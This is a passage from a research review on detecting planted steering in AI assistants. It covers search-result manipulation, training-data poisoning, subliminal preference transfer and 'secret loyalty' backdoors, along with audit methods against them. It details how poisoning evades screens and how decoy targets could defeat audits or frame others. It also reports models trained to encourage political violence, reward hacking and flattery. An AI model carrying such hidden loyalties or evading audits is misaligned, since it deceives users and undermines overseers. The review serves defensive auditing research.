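The accounts posed as news outlets or experts and mixed paid articles with reposted news and company announcements. This padding doesn't weaken any of the three signals, because adding a news story doesn't change the titles, clients and dates that the accounts share. FRAUDAR's score resists camouflage for a similar reason. Padding may even reduce an account's influence. On Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu, the accounts that assistants cited had a smaller share of padding than those they never cited.

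Timing gave further evidence. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the researchers measured how often an account was active in the same week as another account promoting the same client. The figure for the median small client was 61.5% of weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers randomly shifted the accounts' calendars. Copies also moved quickly between platforms, with a median delay of 32 minutes within pairs of accounts that regularly shared titles.

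These signals identify a network but not necessarily the client behind a particular list, because the list also names competitors. A list's wording can help identify the client. Among lists that assistants cited, 42% of those linked to the network repeated a brand name in the last paragraph, compared with 16% of the others. An investigator could also compare many lists from the same network, because the client should rank first each time while the competitors vary.

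Steering is harder to detect from the text alone when the format changes. In March 2026, Chinese national television showed how a GEO service had made assistants recommend a fictitious product. Rankings made up 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' paid articles in December 2025 and 18% in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign changed format within days. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings were misleading, then gave the brand's supposedly real position.

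Text detectors can still work well on known attacks. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and Jin (2026) had a language model score pages for five persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and claims of scarcity. Their detector caught 90% of one kind of attack and 96% of another, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest pages. They did not test it on a network that was adapting its style to new conditions.

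Publishers sometimes reveal their aim by accidentally leaving instructions to a language model in the published text. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 propaganda sites and found such instructions on 50 of them. In one article about Jeffrey Epstein, the leftover text included a completed task to talk positively about Vladimir Putin. A reader who considered only the article's main subject would have missed that Putin was a target.

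### Removing a source and asking again

An auditor can also start from the AI system's answers. The basic test is to ask a question many times, remove one source, ask again, and see which recommendations change. The system must let the auditor control or exclude sources.

Testers need to ask each question several times because the answers vary even without steering. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian town, and the replies ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. When Tang and colleagues asked the same assistant a question three times, the answers were consistent in naming or omitting the client only 71% of the time.

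Suppose the kettle seller has published a self-ranking list and had two copies placed on other sites. An auditor asks for a good kettle 100 times under each condition and counts the answers that name each brand. The figures are invented.

| Pages available | Seller's kettle | Famous rival A | Famous rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| All except the seller's list | 57 | 86 | 79 |
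| All except the list and its copies | 14 | 84 | 81 |
| No web search | 3 | 83 | 78 |

Removing the list alone seems to have no effect. The three-point difference is well within chance, since the standard error is about seven points with 100 answers per condition. The kettle's count falls only when the copies are removed too. The auditor therefore first has to use source-side evidence to decide which pages to remove together.

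Tang and colleagues found that Baidu's assistant Wenxin described bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king, in two of three runs. In one of those runs, Wenxin cited an article by a network account and a page on another site, PCauto. The two shared a 2,630-character passage. In the other run, it cited only the PCauto page, so removing the network's article would not have removed the source.

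Removing the pages barely changes the results for the famous rivals in the table, because those brands are in the model's training data and on plenty of other pages. Obscure brands would therefore make better decoys against this test than well-known ones. If the list also praised four unknown brands in which the seller had no stake, the seller's brand and the four decoys would all drop when the pages were removed. The test would show how the pages affected the answer but not which brand the seller wanted to promote. To learn that, the auditor would have to look at who owned or paid for the pages. No study described here tried the test with several planted brands.

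GDI ran a real removal test on Claude with a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim differed by three (10 against 13). This is too small a difference to interpret, because the two groups, treated as independent samples, differ by 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The exclusion list clearly changed the sources, but we would need a much larger test to tell whether it changed the answers.

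If the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, there is a quicker method. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and calculates how much less likely it becomes when a document is missing. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), a set of documents *C* and one document *d*, the score is

(1/*n*) × [log *P*(*y* | *C*) − log *P*(*y* | *C* without *d*)]

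A positive score means the document made that answer more likely. The method is fast because the model doesn't have to write anything new, but for the same reason it doesn't show which kettle would have replaced the first one.

Assistants that search several times are harder to audit. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from the results a search agent had used, then reran the later steps. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent needed a page that named the governor but not his party, because without the name it would not have known whom to search for next. Of 23,322 document observations, 35.7% involved a document that was useless on its own but helped the agent. The study used one small model and Wikipedia questions, so the share may differ for other models or questions. But an auditor who removes a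 page only from the final step, or checks only pages that name the kettle, could miss the page that steered the search.

The citations shown in an answer are an incomplete list of what to remove. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without giving any citations. An answer may also cite a page that had no effect on it. In Tang and colleagues' data, answers named a client 59% of the time when a cited page mentioned it and 15% when none did, but a popular brand would appear more often in both answers and cited pages even if no page had influenced the answer.

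### Measuring a shift when the target is known

The test is much simpler when the auditor knows what someone is trying to promote. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with and without a labelled drug advert before the case, and kept everything else the same. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6% with the advert, in a study of 258,559 answers.

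Without the 35% baseline, an investigator might have attributed the full 47.6% of choices to the adverts, when most of them would have occurred anyway. The effect also varied widely around the average, and in four cases models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Checking whether the answers were medically sound would often have missed the effect, since the models were often switching between appropriate treatments. Asking the models for their reasons would not have helped much either, since only 29.9% of a subset of written answers mentioned the advert.

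A study of online shops also had known names to look for. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and checked the answers for risky shops, such as those that impersonated real retailers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that such shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. These figures measure how often users encounter a risky shop, but not how much any planted page contributed. Measuring that would take a second round of questions with the suspect pages removed, which the study didn't include.

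### What search companies have done

In May 2026, Google revised its written spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses*. Gizmodo adds that Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it from results.

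Google may have started acting earlier. Ray examined more than 40 sites whose search traffic began to fall around 20 January 2026. Many had published large numbers of self-ranking lists, but most had also used other questionable tactics, so the lists may not have been the only cause. Wells found no sustained fall in AI citations of such lists between December 2025 and February 2026. Ray later noticed that some AI Overviews included warnings about "self-proclaimed experts", and took the gap between citations and recommendations as a sign that Google had changed how it used the lists.

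OpenAI has said ChatGPT cites its sources openly and filters harmful content, and that the company is working to detect covert influence campaigns, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The developers of the TildeOpen language model removed Pravda sites from its training data, but this would not stop a search tool from retrieving the sites later.

AI assistants were still citing planted pages in October 2026. Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants about product categories that the Chinese network was targeting. Among the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, accounts in the network had written 18% of those cited by Wenxin and 2% of those cited by Google's AI Overviews. These figures are minimums because they exclude copies on other sites. Including copies with matching titles or bylines raised the shares to 22% and 3%.

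## Poisoned training data that favours one entity

An auditor can remove a planted web page and ask the question again, but removing a document's influence from a trained model usually means retraining it. Finding planted text before training therefore takes much less work. Screening a training set is the closest counterpart in AI auditing to the search for purchased reviews, because in both cases the investigator has thousands of small contributions from many people, a few of which may serve a common purpose.

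*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manipulator could get biased examples into training data. Companies fine-tune models on pairs of instructions and responses, which they often buy from vendors. The vendors may use thousands of remote contractors with little supervision, and a manipulator could pay some of them to add examples that favour a brand. A contractor could defend a slightly biased response as a matter of style.

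In the researchers' test, 25 examples that advertised an invented shop called Gibble made up 0.25% of the training set. The resulting model advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries of product reviews. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers did so in 76.9% of its summaries.

### Ten examples in a thousand

PoisonForge used even fewer poisoned examples, mixing ten with a thousand clean ones. Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models, taking the clean examples from 20 tasks and the poisoned ones from a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned responses mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person, either once or five times.

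Eleven of the 12 models, each in its best setting, put the planted item in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all settings was 38.8%. Spillover averaged 0.47%, although two models averaged more than 1%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

An auditor who tests the wrong task will therefore see almost no sign of the poisoning. At the average rates, 500 unrelated requests would produce the planted name two or three times, which an auditor would notice only if they already suspected that name. Ten requests for a poem would produce it about four times.

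Short, open-ended requests are a sensible place to start looking for the planted item, because it appeared most often when the request left the model the most freedom. Average success was 39% for poems, where the user's input was about three words long, 22% for stories based on a summary of about 35 words, and 12% for stories that had to include a longer list of facts.

Searching the training data for whatever the model favours can also fail. In one setting, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years from a longer list. The models then used an average of 39 of the listed years, 82% of which had not appeared in the poisoned examples. These extra years work like decoy targets, although nobody wrote them into the data. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

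The results depend on how the developer trains the model. Most runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights instead, average attack success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. Training all the weights is not a dependable defence, however, because Chaudhari and colleagues also did so in some tests and had success rates of 47% to 83% on the tasks they targeted.

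The PoisonForge training sets also contained no unpoisoned examples of the target task. Unpoisoned poems would probably have weakened the attack, but without them the poison would have been easier to find, since every poem in the data mentioned the same thing. Sun and colleagues did not test any methods for screening the data.

### What the screens caught

Chaudhari and colleagues tried several screens that examine one example at a time, and none worked. One used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The poisoned responses averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so the poisoned ones looked more natural. A language model that scored each example for bias gave poisoned and clean examples similar scores.

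*Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, tested screens that compare each example with the rest of the data. The study came from LASR Labs, a London research programme. The researchers planted a liking for either turkeys or the United Kingdom. Some training sets included prompts that invited the model to talk about the entity, while others consisted entirely of short answers that carried the preference without mentioning the entity.

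The word-frequency screen flagged examples containing words unusually common compared with a clean reference set. The meaning screen flagged examples that resembled others in the suspect set more than anything in the reference set. A language model looked for suspicious themes across the data, then checked each example against them. For comparison, the researchers removed a random tenth of each set.

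The table shows the share of poisoned examples each screen caught and, in brackets, the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged. The last two columns have no false-positive rate because those sets contained no clean examples.

| Screen | Inviting prompts, turkeys | Inviting prompts, UK | Hidden liking, turkeys | Hidden liking, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 10% | 10% |
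| Language model | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 4% | 10% |
| Word frequency | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 2% | 6% |
| Meaning | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 16% | 7% |

The meaning screen did well on only one of the four sets, the one about turkeys. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the public examples the researchers started from, so prompts about them formed a tight cluster, while extra prompts about the UK, which appears in 2.2%, blended in. If a manipulator planted a preference for both, the screen would probably detect the turkeys and miss the UK. An obscure decoy could therefore protect a well-known true target, though the study planted only one entity at a time.

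Even the 68% detection rate is less useful when poison is rare. A quarter of that training set was poisoned, so about 96% of the screen's flags would have been correct. PoisonForge used ten poisoned examples in about a thousand. At the same detection and false-positive rates, the screen would flag about seven of those ten, along with about ten clean examples. It would probably catch fewer than seven, because each poisoned example would have fewer others to resemble.

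The word-frequency screen can also flag clean data because it is unusual. The researchers had set the screen to flag 10% of clean examples, but it flagged 77.6% of a clean set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse.

### Subliminal learning

The hidden-liking data was based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that has no visible connection to that preference. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with new preferences in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

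Researchers told one model, the teacher, to love a particular politician, then had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists and asked it to name its favourite politician. In one case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction named him in about 0.06%.

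Screening for Trump's name cannot catch this, because the data contains only numbers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

The effect is possible because a preference can slightly change the probability of everything the teacher writes, including digits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that if a student and teacher started as the same model, a small enough training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

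The effect is real but unreliable. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost no effect, and some student models became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights.

The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. An auditor who used a different system prompt could easily miss such a preference.

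### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning usually requires the student and teacher to be closely related. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that limit by having the teacher answer ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. The teacher favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the UK, and filters removed answers that visibly referred to the favourite. One remaining example in the UK data converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. The preferences still transferred to unrelated models in nearly every combination.

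The researchers tried 11 defences. Some versions of these defences had far more information than a real screener would, including the target's name and a description of the attack. None of the word-frequency or language-model screens caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The fully informed language model caught 5.8% of the UK data and 1.4% of the Catholicism data. Without that information, it caught at most 1.2% of any poisoned set, but flagged 7.8% of a clean set.

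Both kinds of screen caught every poisoned example in a standard attack that used a fixed trigger word. They failed on Phantom Transfer because individual examples contained so little visible evidence.

Having another model reword every answer helped more, but not consistently. GPT-4.1 mini named Catholicism as a favourite in 66% of its answers after random removal and 32% after rewording. For the UK, the share was higher after rewording, at 52% compared with 36%. Filtering with a classifier trained on examples of the same four poisons eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

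In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post about an earlier version, the same team says it cannot identify the poison in the data even when it knows the target. The team also reports that the pro-Stalin data was full of language about "forging ahead". Such phrases may explain why the classifier succeeded only with Stalin.

The strength of the effect was hard to predict. In a test with 30 public figures, many of the planted preferences took hold, but some barely did. The preferences also spread to similar entities. After random removal, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers, and either Catholicism or a closely related tradition, such as Eastern Orthodoxy, in 88%. An auditor might detect a bias towards Christianity and still be unsure which church the manipulator meant to favour.

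One important weakness of Phantom Transfer as an attack is that its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few dishonest contractors could plant adverts for Gibble, but they could not easily supply 40% of a training set, though the supplier of a whole dataset could.

### Finding a preference nobody has named

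Two newer methods search for a hidden preference without a list of suspects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the instruction that the teacher received. For a possible instruction *s*, they calculate the average of

−log *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

over the dataset, where *x* is a request and *y* the teacher's response. A low value means that a model with that instruction would be likely to write the data. With enough unfiltered data, the teacher's real instruction should give the lowest value.

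Trying every possible instruction would take far too long, so SALVE first finds a set of numbers that works like an instruction, then has the model put it into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, including one in which a language model proposed instructions, never named it.

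Egan and colleagues compare several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and record how the weights change. For any direction of change, they calculate

ρ = variance across datasets / (mean across datasets)²

Skills have a high ρ because they differ between datasets, as code and conversation require different things. A preference that the teacher adds to everything has a low ρ. The investigator can then amplify the low-ρ direction in the model to see what it represents. In tests with animal preferences, this method revealed the hidden preference without the investigator having to specify what to look for.

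This resembles comparing several orders from the same review vendor, and reusing the same decoys would probably defeat it too. A teacher model prompted to favour five brands would add all five preferences to every dataset, and the method might return a mixture of them. The animal experiments planted one preference at a time, so we can only infer how either method would handle decoys.

### How far the comparison with reviews holds

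A training example is often only an instruction and a response, with no record of who wrote it or when, whereas a purchased review comes with an account, a product and a date. If a vendor kept contributor names, an investigator could draw a graph linking contributors to the brands they mention, then search it for dense blocks as FRAUDAR does. A contractor's honest examples would not lower a block's score. None of these studies tried this method.

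Near-duplicates are a weaker clue, because a language model can word every example differently. Rewording should affect dense co-occurrence less when the poisoned examples name their target. Suppose 25 of 10,000 examples promote one name. If the name is Gibble, a simple count will reveal it, because the clean examples never mention it. If the name is the UK, about 220 examples would mention it anyway, give or take 15, so another 25 would not stand out.

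Counting mentions of the UK separately for each task would help detect the poisoning. If 500 of the examples are product summaries, about 11 would normally mention the UK, give or take three. Putting all 25 poisoned examples among the product summaries would raise the count to 36. As with purchased reviews, false targets would only make the tampering easier to detect. Counting would not detect subliminal data, because it would contain no mentions to count.

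Hu and colleagues also studied a method that plants a trait without fake contributions, by selecting suitable examples from a genuine dataset. Checking the contributors would not reveal the manipulation, because it lies in the selection. SALVE could still describe the planted trait, which in these tests was flattery or harmful behaviour.

All these methods require the training data, which developers rarely share. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who plants the bias and then offers the model for download. This developer can poison as much of the data as they like because nobody else will screen it. Das and colleagues found it easier to make a model speak badly of a topic than to make it speak well, so an auditor should also check whether the model speaks badly of a brand's competitors.

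## Models trained to serve one politician

An auditor who cannot see a model's training data has to look for planted preferences in its answers. Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works on models with a secret loyalty, meaning models that covertly serve one person or organisation, called the principal. They also trained the models to treat similar people normally, so their experiment is one of the few to test a kind of decoy directly.

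The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The principal was a real politician, whom they call A. The planted behaviour was supposed to appear when a conversation contained evidence that the user held extreme views and that acting on them would benefit A. Under this activation condition, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even to commit violence or sabotage. In all other conversations it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

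The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations of three kinds:

- An extremist wants to help A, and the model encourages them. These made up about 65% of the set.
- A user talks about A in a similar way, but the activation condition is absent, and the model refuses.
- An extremist wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

The researchers then tested the models on new conversations, written by a different language model from those that wrote the training data. Models of all three sizes encouraged about 70% of the extremists who wanted to help A. They gave such encouragement in at most 2.5% of conversations without the activation condition and at most 1% of conversations involving other politicians.

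### What the refusals did

The other politicians in the third group are matched non-targets. To measure the effect of the refusals, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model on the first group alone. The table shows how often each 7B model gave the planted kind of answer.

| Test conversation | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist wants to help A | 69.5% | 77% |
| Activation condition absent | 1.5% | 22% |
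| Extremist wants to help another politician | 0% | 19% |

The last row, which the researchers call "principal selectivity", fell from 100% to 81%. The true fall was probably smaller. The researchers checked ten conversations that the language model judge had flagged for the wrong politician, and three of those flags were mistakes. At that error rate, the fall of 19 percentage points would be closer to 13.

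The spillover was concentrated on politicians who resembled A. One of them accounted for nine of the 19 errors but appeared in only 17 of the 100 conversations, while another appeared in 11 and produced none. Lamerton and Roger concluded that this model had learned loyalty to a type of politician.

Most of the errors in the second row came from extremists who wanted to act against A. The model without refusals encouraged 39% of them, compared with 5% of users who had no extreme views. An auditor who saw those answers first could easily conclude that someone had trained the model to harm A. This false lead was unintentional, and the refusals removed almost all of it.

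The second model lacked both kinds of refusal, so the experiment does not show how much of the narrowing came from the matched non-targets alone.

### Audits at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors increasing amounts of information and tried five fixed techniques at each level. The first was to ask the model about its loyalty. The second and third were forms of prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, or of a "hidden scratchpad" for private planning, and lets the model continue. In the fourth, they removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". In the fifth, the model questioned itself by writing the user's messages as well as its own.

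Each technique used ten prompts with three answers to each, giving 150 answers per model at every level. An answer counted as a detection only if it matched the actual loyalty, and the researchers checked every candidate detection by hand.

They also diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total, and audited a 7B model trained on each mixture. These three models still encouraged between 56% and 65% of extremists who wanted to help A.

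| Level | What the auditor knew | Detections, undiluted models | Detections, diluted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 3–6% | 0–1% |
| 5 | The politician and the activation condition | 5–17% | 1–4% |

The highest success rate at level 4 was 17%, from asking the 7B model direct questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a longer paper, says that direct questions never succeeded. That was true of Lamerton and Roger's earlier results, which were based on fewer answers, but not of their final ones.

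The model without refusals also went undetected at the first three levels, so the matched non-targets cannot explain the zeros. A more likely reason is that most of these techniques prompt the model to describe its loyalty, while the training only taught the model to act on that loyalty. The refusals clearly made the loyalty narrower, but the audits did not show that this made it harder to find.

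The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing agent built on a language model, which Anthropic released in 2025. Petri follows a short written instruction to hold a conversation of several turns with the model being tested, then has other language models score the transcript for qualities such as how concerning it is. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 of these conversations for each model and level. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models scored about the same as the original Qwen models.

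Knowing the activation condition but not the politician's name did not help an auditor, even one who could hold a realistic conversation. An auditor posing as an extremist has to choose a politician the extremist wants to help, and if that choice is wrong, a model trained with refusals will refuse, as a safe model should.

### Loyal-looking answers from untrained models

At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of A who were willing to do something drastic. Human readers found the planted behaviour in 40% of the conversations with the trained 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations with the untouched 1.5B model. An auditor who tested only the untouched model, knowing what to look for, would have had good reason to report a secret loyalty that did not exist.

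The planted behaviour is helping a user with something terrible, which a small model with weak safeguards may do for anyone. The refusals in the training data may have made the trained 1.5B model more cautious than the original, but 20 conversations with each model are too few to be sure.

The five fixed techniques were left with no detections on untouched models after the researchers removed the false ones. Across all the models, the language model that screened the answers flagged 106 as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers confirmed 71. They had warned it that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives. For example, a model whose answer is prefilled with "My loyalty is to" will tend to supply a name.

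A model can also have a real preference that nobody planted. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 users found Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looking up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from what the model knew about its own origins. An audit could have shown that Grok treated Musk differently from other people, but auditors would have needed other evidence to tell whether someone had arranged this.

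### Swapping the politician's name

To separate loyalty to A from a general willingness to help extremists, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model, changing only the name to that of each of four other politicians. With the five fixed techniques, the model's answers revealed loyalty to A 18% of the time, and to each of the others 4% to 8% of the time.

The result points weakly to A. The count was nine out of 50 answers for A and two to four out of 50 for each alternative, and the margins of error overlap. Petri gave a similar result, scoring A higher on three of its four measures. When the researchers repeated the Petri version at level 4 without telling it the activation condition, A no longer stood out.

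The test conversations are better evidence that the loyalty was specific to A. In them, the 7B model encouraged 69.5% of A's extremists and none of the other politicians'. The researchers could write those conversations because they knew what they had trained. An outside auditor would have to reconstruct the activation condition closely enough to get a similar contrast. Even with a full description of that condition, Petri brought out the behaviour in only three of 20 conversations with one diluted model and in none with the other two.

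Once an auditor has the right name and condition, comparing the target with matched non-targets helps reveal the manipulation. In the model with refusals, the gap between A and everyone else is about 70 percentage points. In the model without them, the politician most affected by spillover got the planted answer in nine of 17 conversations, or 53%, compared with 77% for A. An auditor who happened to choose that politician as the control would have seen a much smaller gap, and with only a few dozen conversations might have seen none.

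The test would mislead the auditor if one of the controls were a decoy. If the trainer had planted loyalties to both A and B, swapping one name for the other would make no difference, and the auditor might attribute the answers to weak safeguards, as with the untouched 1.5B model. Using several controls reduces this risk. If the auditor tested only A and B, their equal scores would suggest a model that helps everybody, but two high scores among ten names would look odd.

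### What the training data gave away

Access to the training data made the problem far easier. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each diluted training set on a scale of one to five for how concerning they were as training data. Its instructions did not mention politicians or loyalties.

The monitor's precision fell as poisoned conversations became rarer, but only because it found fewer of them. The number of ordinary conversations it gave the top rating stayed at two in every sample. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% set should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, but only five got the top rating. These misses matter little here, because a single example of a model coaching someone in political violence is enough to start an investigation.

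The result depends on the poisoned data being this blatant. A monitor that looks for concerning content would not flag examples that praise a kettle, and subliminal data contains nothing for it to detect. Lamerton and Roger accept that better-disguised data could defeat this defence.

The amount of data is a more general clue. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a forum post, predicts that a loyalty will usually need more poisoned data than a simple trigger, because the model has to learn whose interests to serve and when. Lamerton and Roger's results fit this prediction. They trained a 7B model to answer an odd sentence about a sunset by declaring its love for A, and it did so every time after 896 examples. The secret loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 examples to reach 70%.

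Matched non-targets give an investigator more evidence. Sorting the conversations by politician would show that extremists are encouraged when they support A and refused when they support anyone else. Each refusal looks harmless on its own, but together they reveal that A is the exception. The experiment did not include this comparison.

### Can an auditor list every possible principal?

Nearly all the detections depended on the auditor already having the politician's name. Whether that is realistic is a matter of dispute.

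Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, considers loyalties that could help somebody seize power. Few people are in a position to plant one in a leading company's model. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in adversarial and allied states and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical employee with access to the training systems raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. Banerjee thinks either list is short enough to test name by name. By contrast, nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might go wrong by accident.

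Banerjee adds that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person who planted it, the company can dismiss that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against governments, which are hard to prosecute or shut out of a network.

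Lamerton and Roger are more pessimistic than Banerjee about the same search. An auditor has to test every principal with every plausible activation condition, and each pair needs about 20 Petri conversations plus scoring. They call a brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities "computationally prohibitive", and recommend starting with the most likely principals and skipping conditions too similar to be worth testing separately.

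The two sides seem mostly to have different lists of principals in mind. With ten activation conditions, 25 principals would take 5,000 conversations, which a large AI company could easily afford. With 2,000 principals, the total is 400,000, which is expensive but perhaps affordable for a model that millions of people will use. The number of conditions is the weaker point in Banerjee's case, since it has no natural limit. An attacker can make a loyalty depend on the user's job, the language of the conversation or a particular piece of news.

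*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* takes a position in between. It agrees that an auditor has fewer candidates to check when looking for a secret loyalty, because the list of principals is finite, while a trigger phrase could be almost anything. But each candidate takes much more work to check. An auditor can check a suspected trigger by typing it in, whereas checking for loyalty to a government requires a set of tests in varied situations and a way to tell favouritism from noise.

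Lamerton and Roger's level 4 results show why each step takes many attempts. If an attempt with the right name has a 4% chance of exposing the loyalty, 20 attempts will expose it a little over half the time. At the rate for the diluted models, 20 attempts would expose it about one time in eight. A clean result for a name on the list would therefore be very weak evidence that the model has no loyalty to that person, unless the auditor had a good idea of the activation condition.

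If planted loyalties spilled over to similar targets, a wrong name on the list would matter less. Banerjee interprets the experiments as showing that these loyalties stay limited to the attacker's chosen target. That is true of Lamerton and Roger's models with refusals, but not of the one without them or of the Phantom Transfer models, whose preference for Catholicism extended to related churches. Attackers seem to need matched non-targets to keep a loyalty narrow, at least with present methods.

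The short list is also specific to the danger Banerjee has in mind, which is that someone on it might stage a coup. An auditor looking for commercial steering would have to consider many thousands of brands, because anybody who sells something might want a model to favour it.

### What false targets would do to the list

Suppose an attacker plants loyalties to five of the 25 high-priority principals, one real and four decoys, and an auditor tests the names in random order with a test that never fails. The auditor would find the first loyalty after about four tests on average, compared with 13 if the attacker had planted only one. As with purchased reviews, the decoys make the tampering easier to detect, but the first name found would be the real principal only one time in five.

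A company does not always need to know which politician a planted loyalty serves. If it finds any such loyalty, it can withdraw the model and go back to an earlier version.

The claim that one catch is enough is much more vulnerable to decoys, because it depends on tracing the loyalty to whoever planted it. An employee who wanted a model to serve himself could also plant a loyalty to a foreign government that auditors already suspect. Auditors would probably test for that loyalty first, find it and blame foreign agents, while the employee kept his access and tried again on the next model. Similarly, a company can buy five-star reviews for a rival's product so that the rival gets blamed for them. An auditor who tested all 25 names would find both loyalties if both names were listed, but the short list is likely to leave out a junior employee.

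If a model appears to serve several principals, investigators would need evidence from outside the model. Banerjee expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical work of planting a loyalty, and so suggests monitoring what employees ask those systems to do. Those records would show who gave the instructions. Similarly, investigators can use shared devices to identify who runs a group of accounts posting purchased reviews, even when the products reviewed don't reveal the operator.

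False targets would have drawbacks for the attacker. If each loyalty needed anything like 60,000 conversations, planting five would take several times as much poisoned data as planting one, and a monitor would have many more chances to catch an example. Each false loyalty would also have to work, so the model would serve people the attacker does not care about. All of this is inference, because Lamerton and Roger planted one loyalty per model.

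### Blind auditing games

Lamerton and Roger designed their audits knowing what they had planted. In a blind auditing game, by contrast, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In the best-known game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model is scored instead of doing the task well. Three of the four teams identified it.

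People can play such a game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with a language-model agent and supplied many more models to audit. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only under certain conditions. For example, one group of models subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic.

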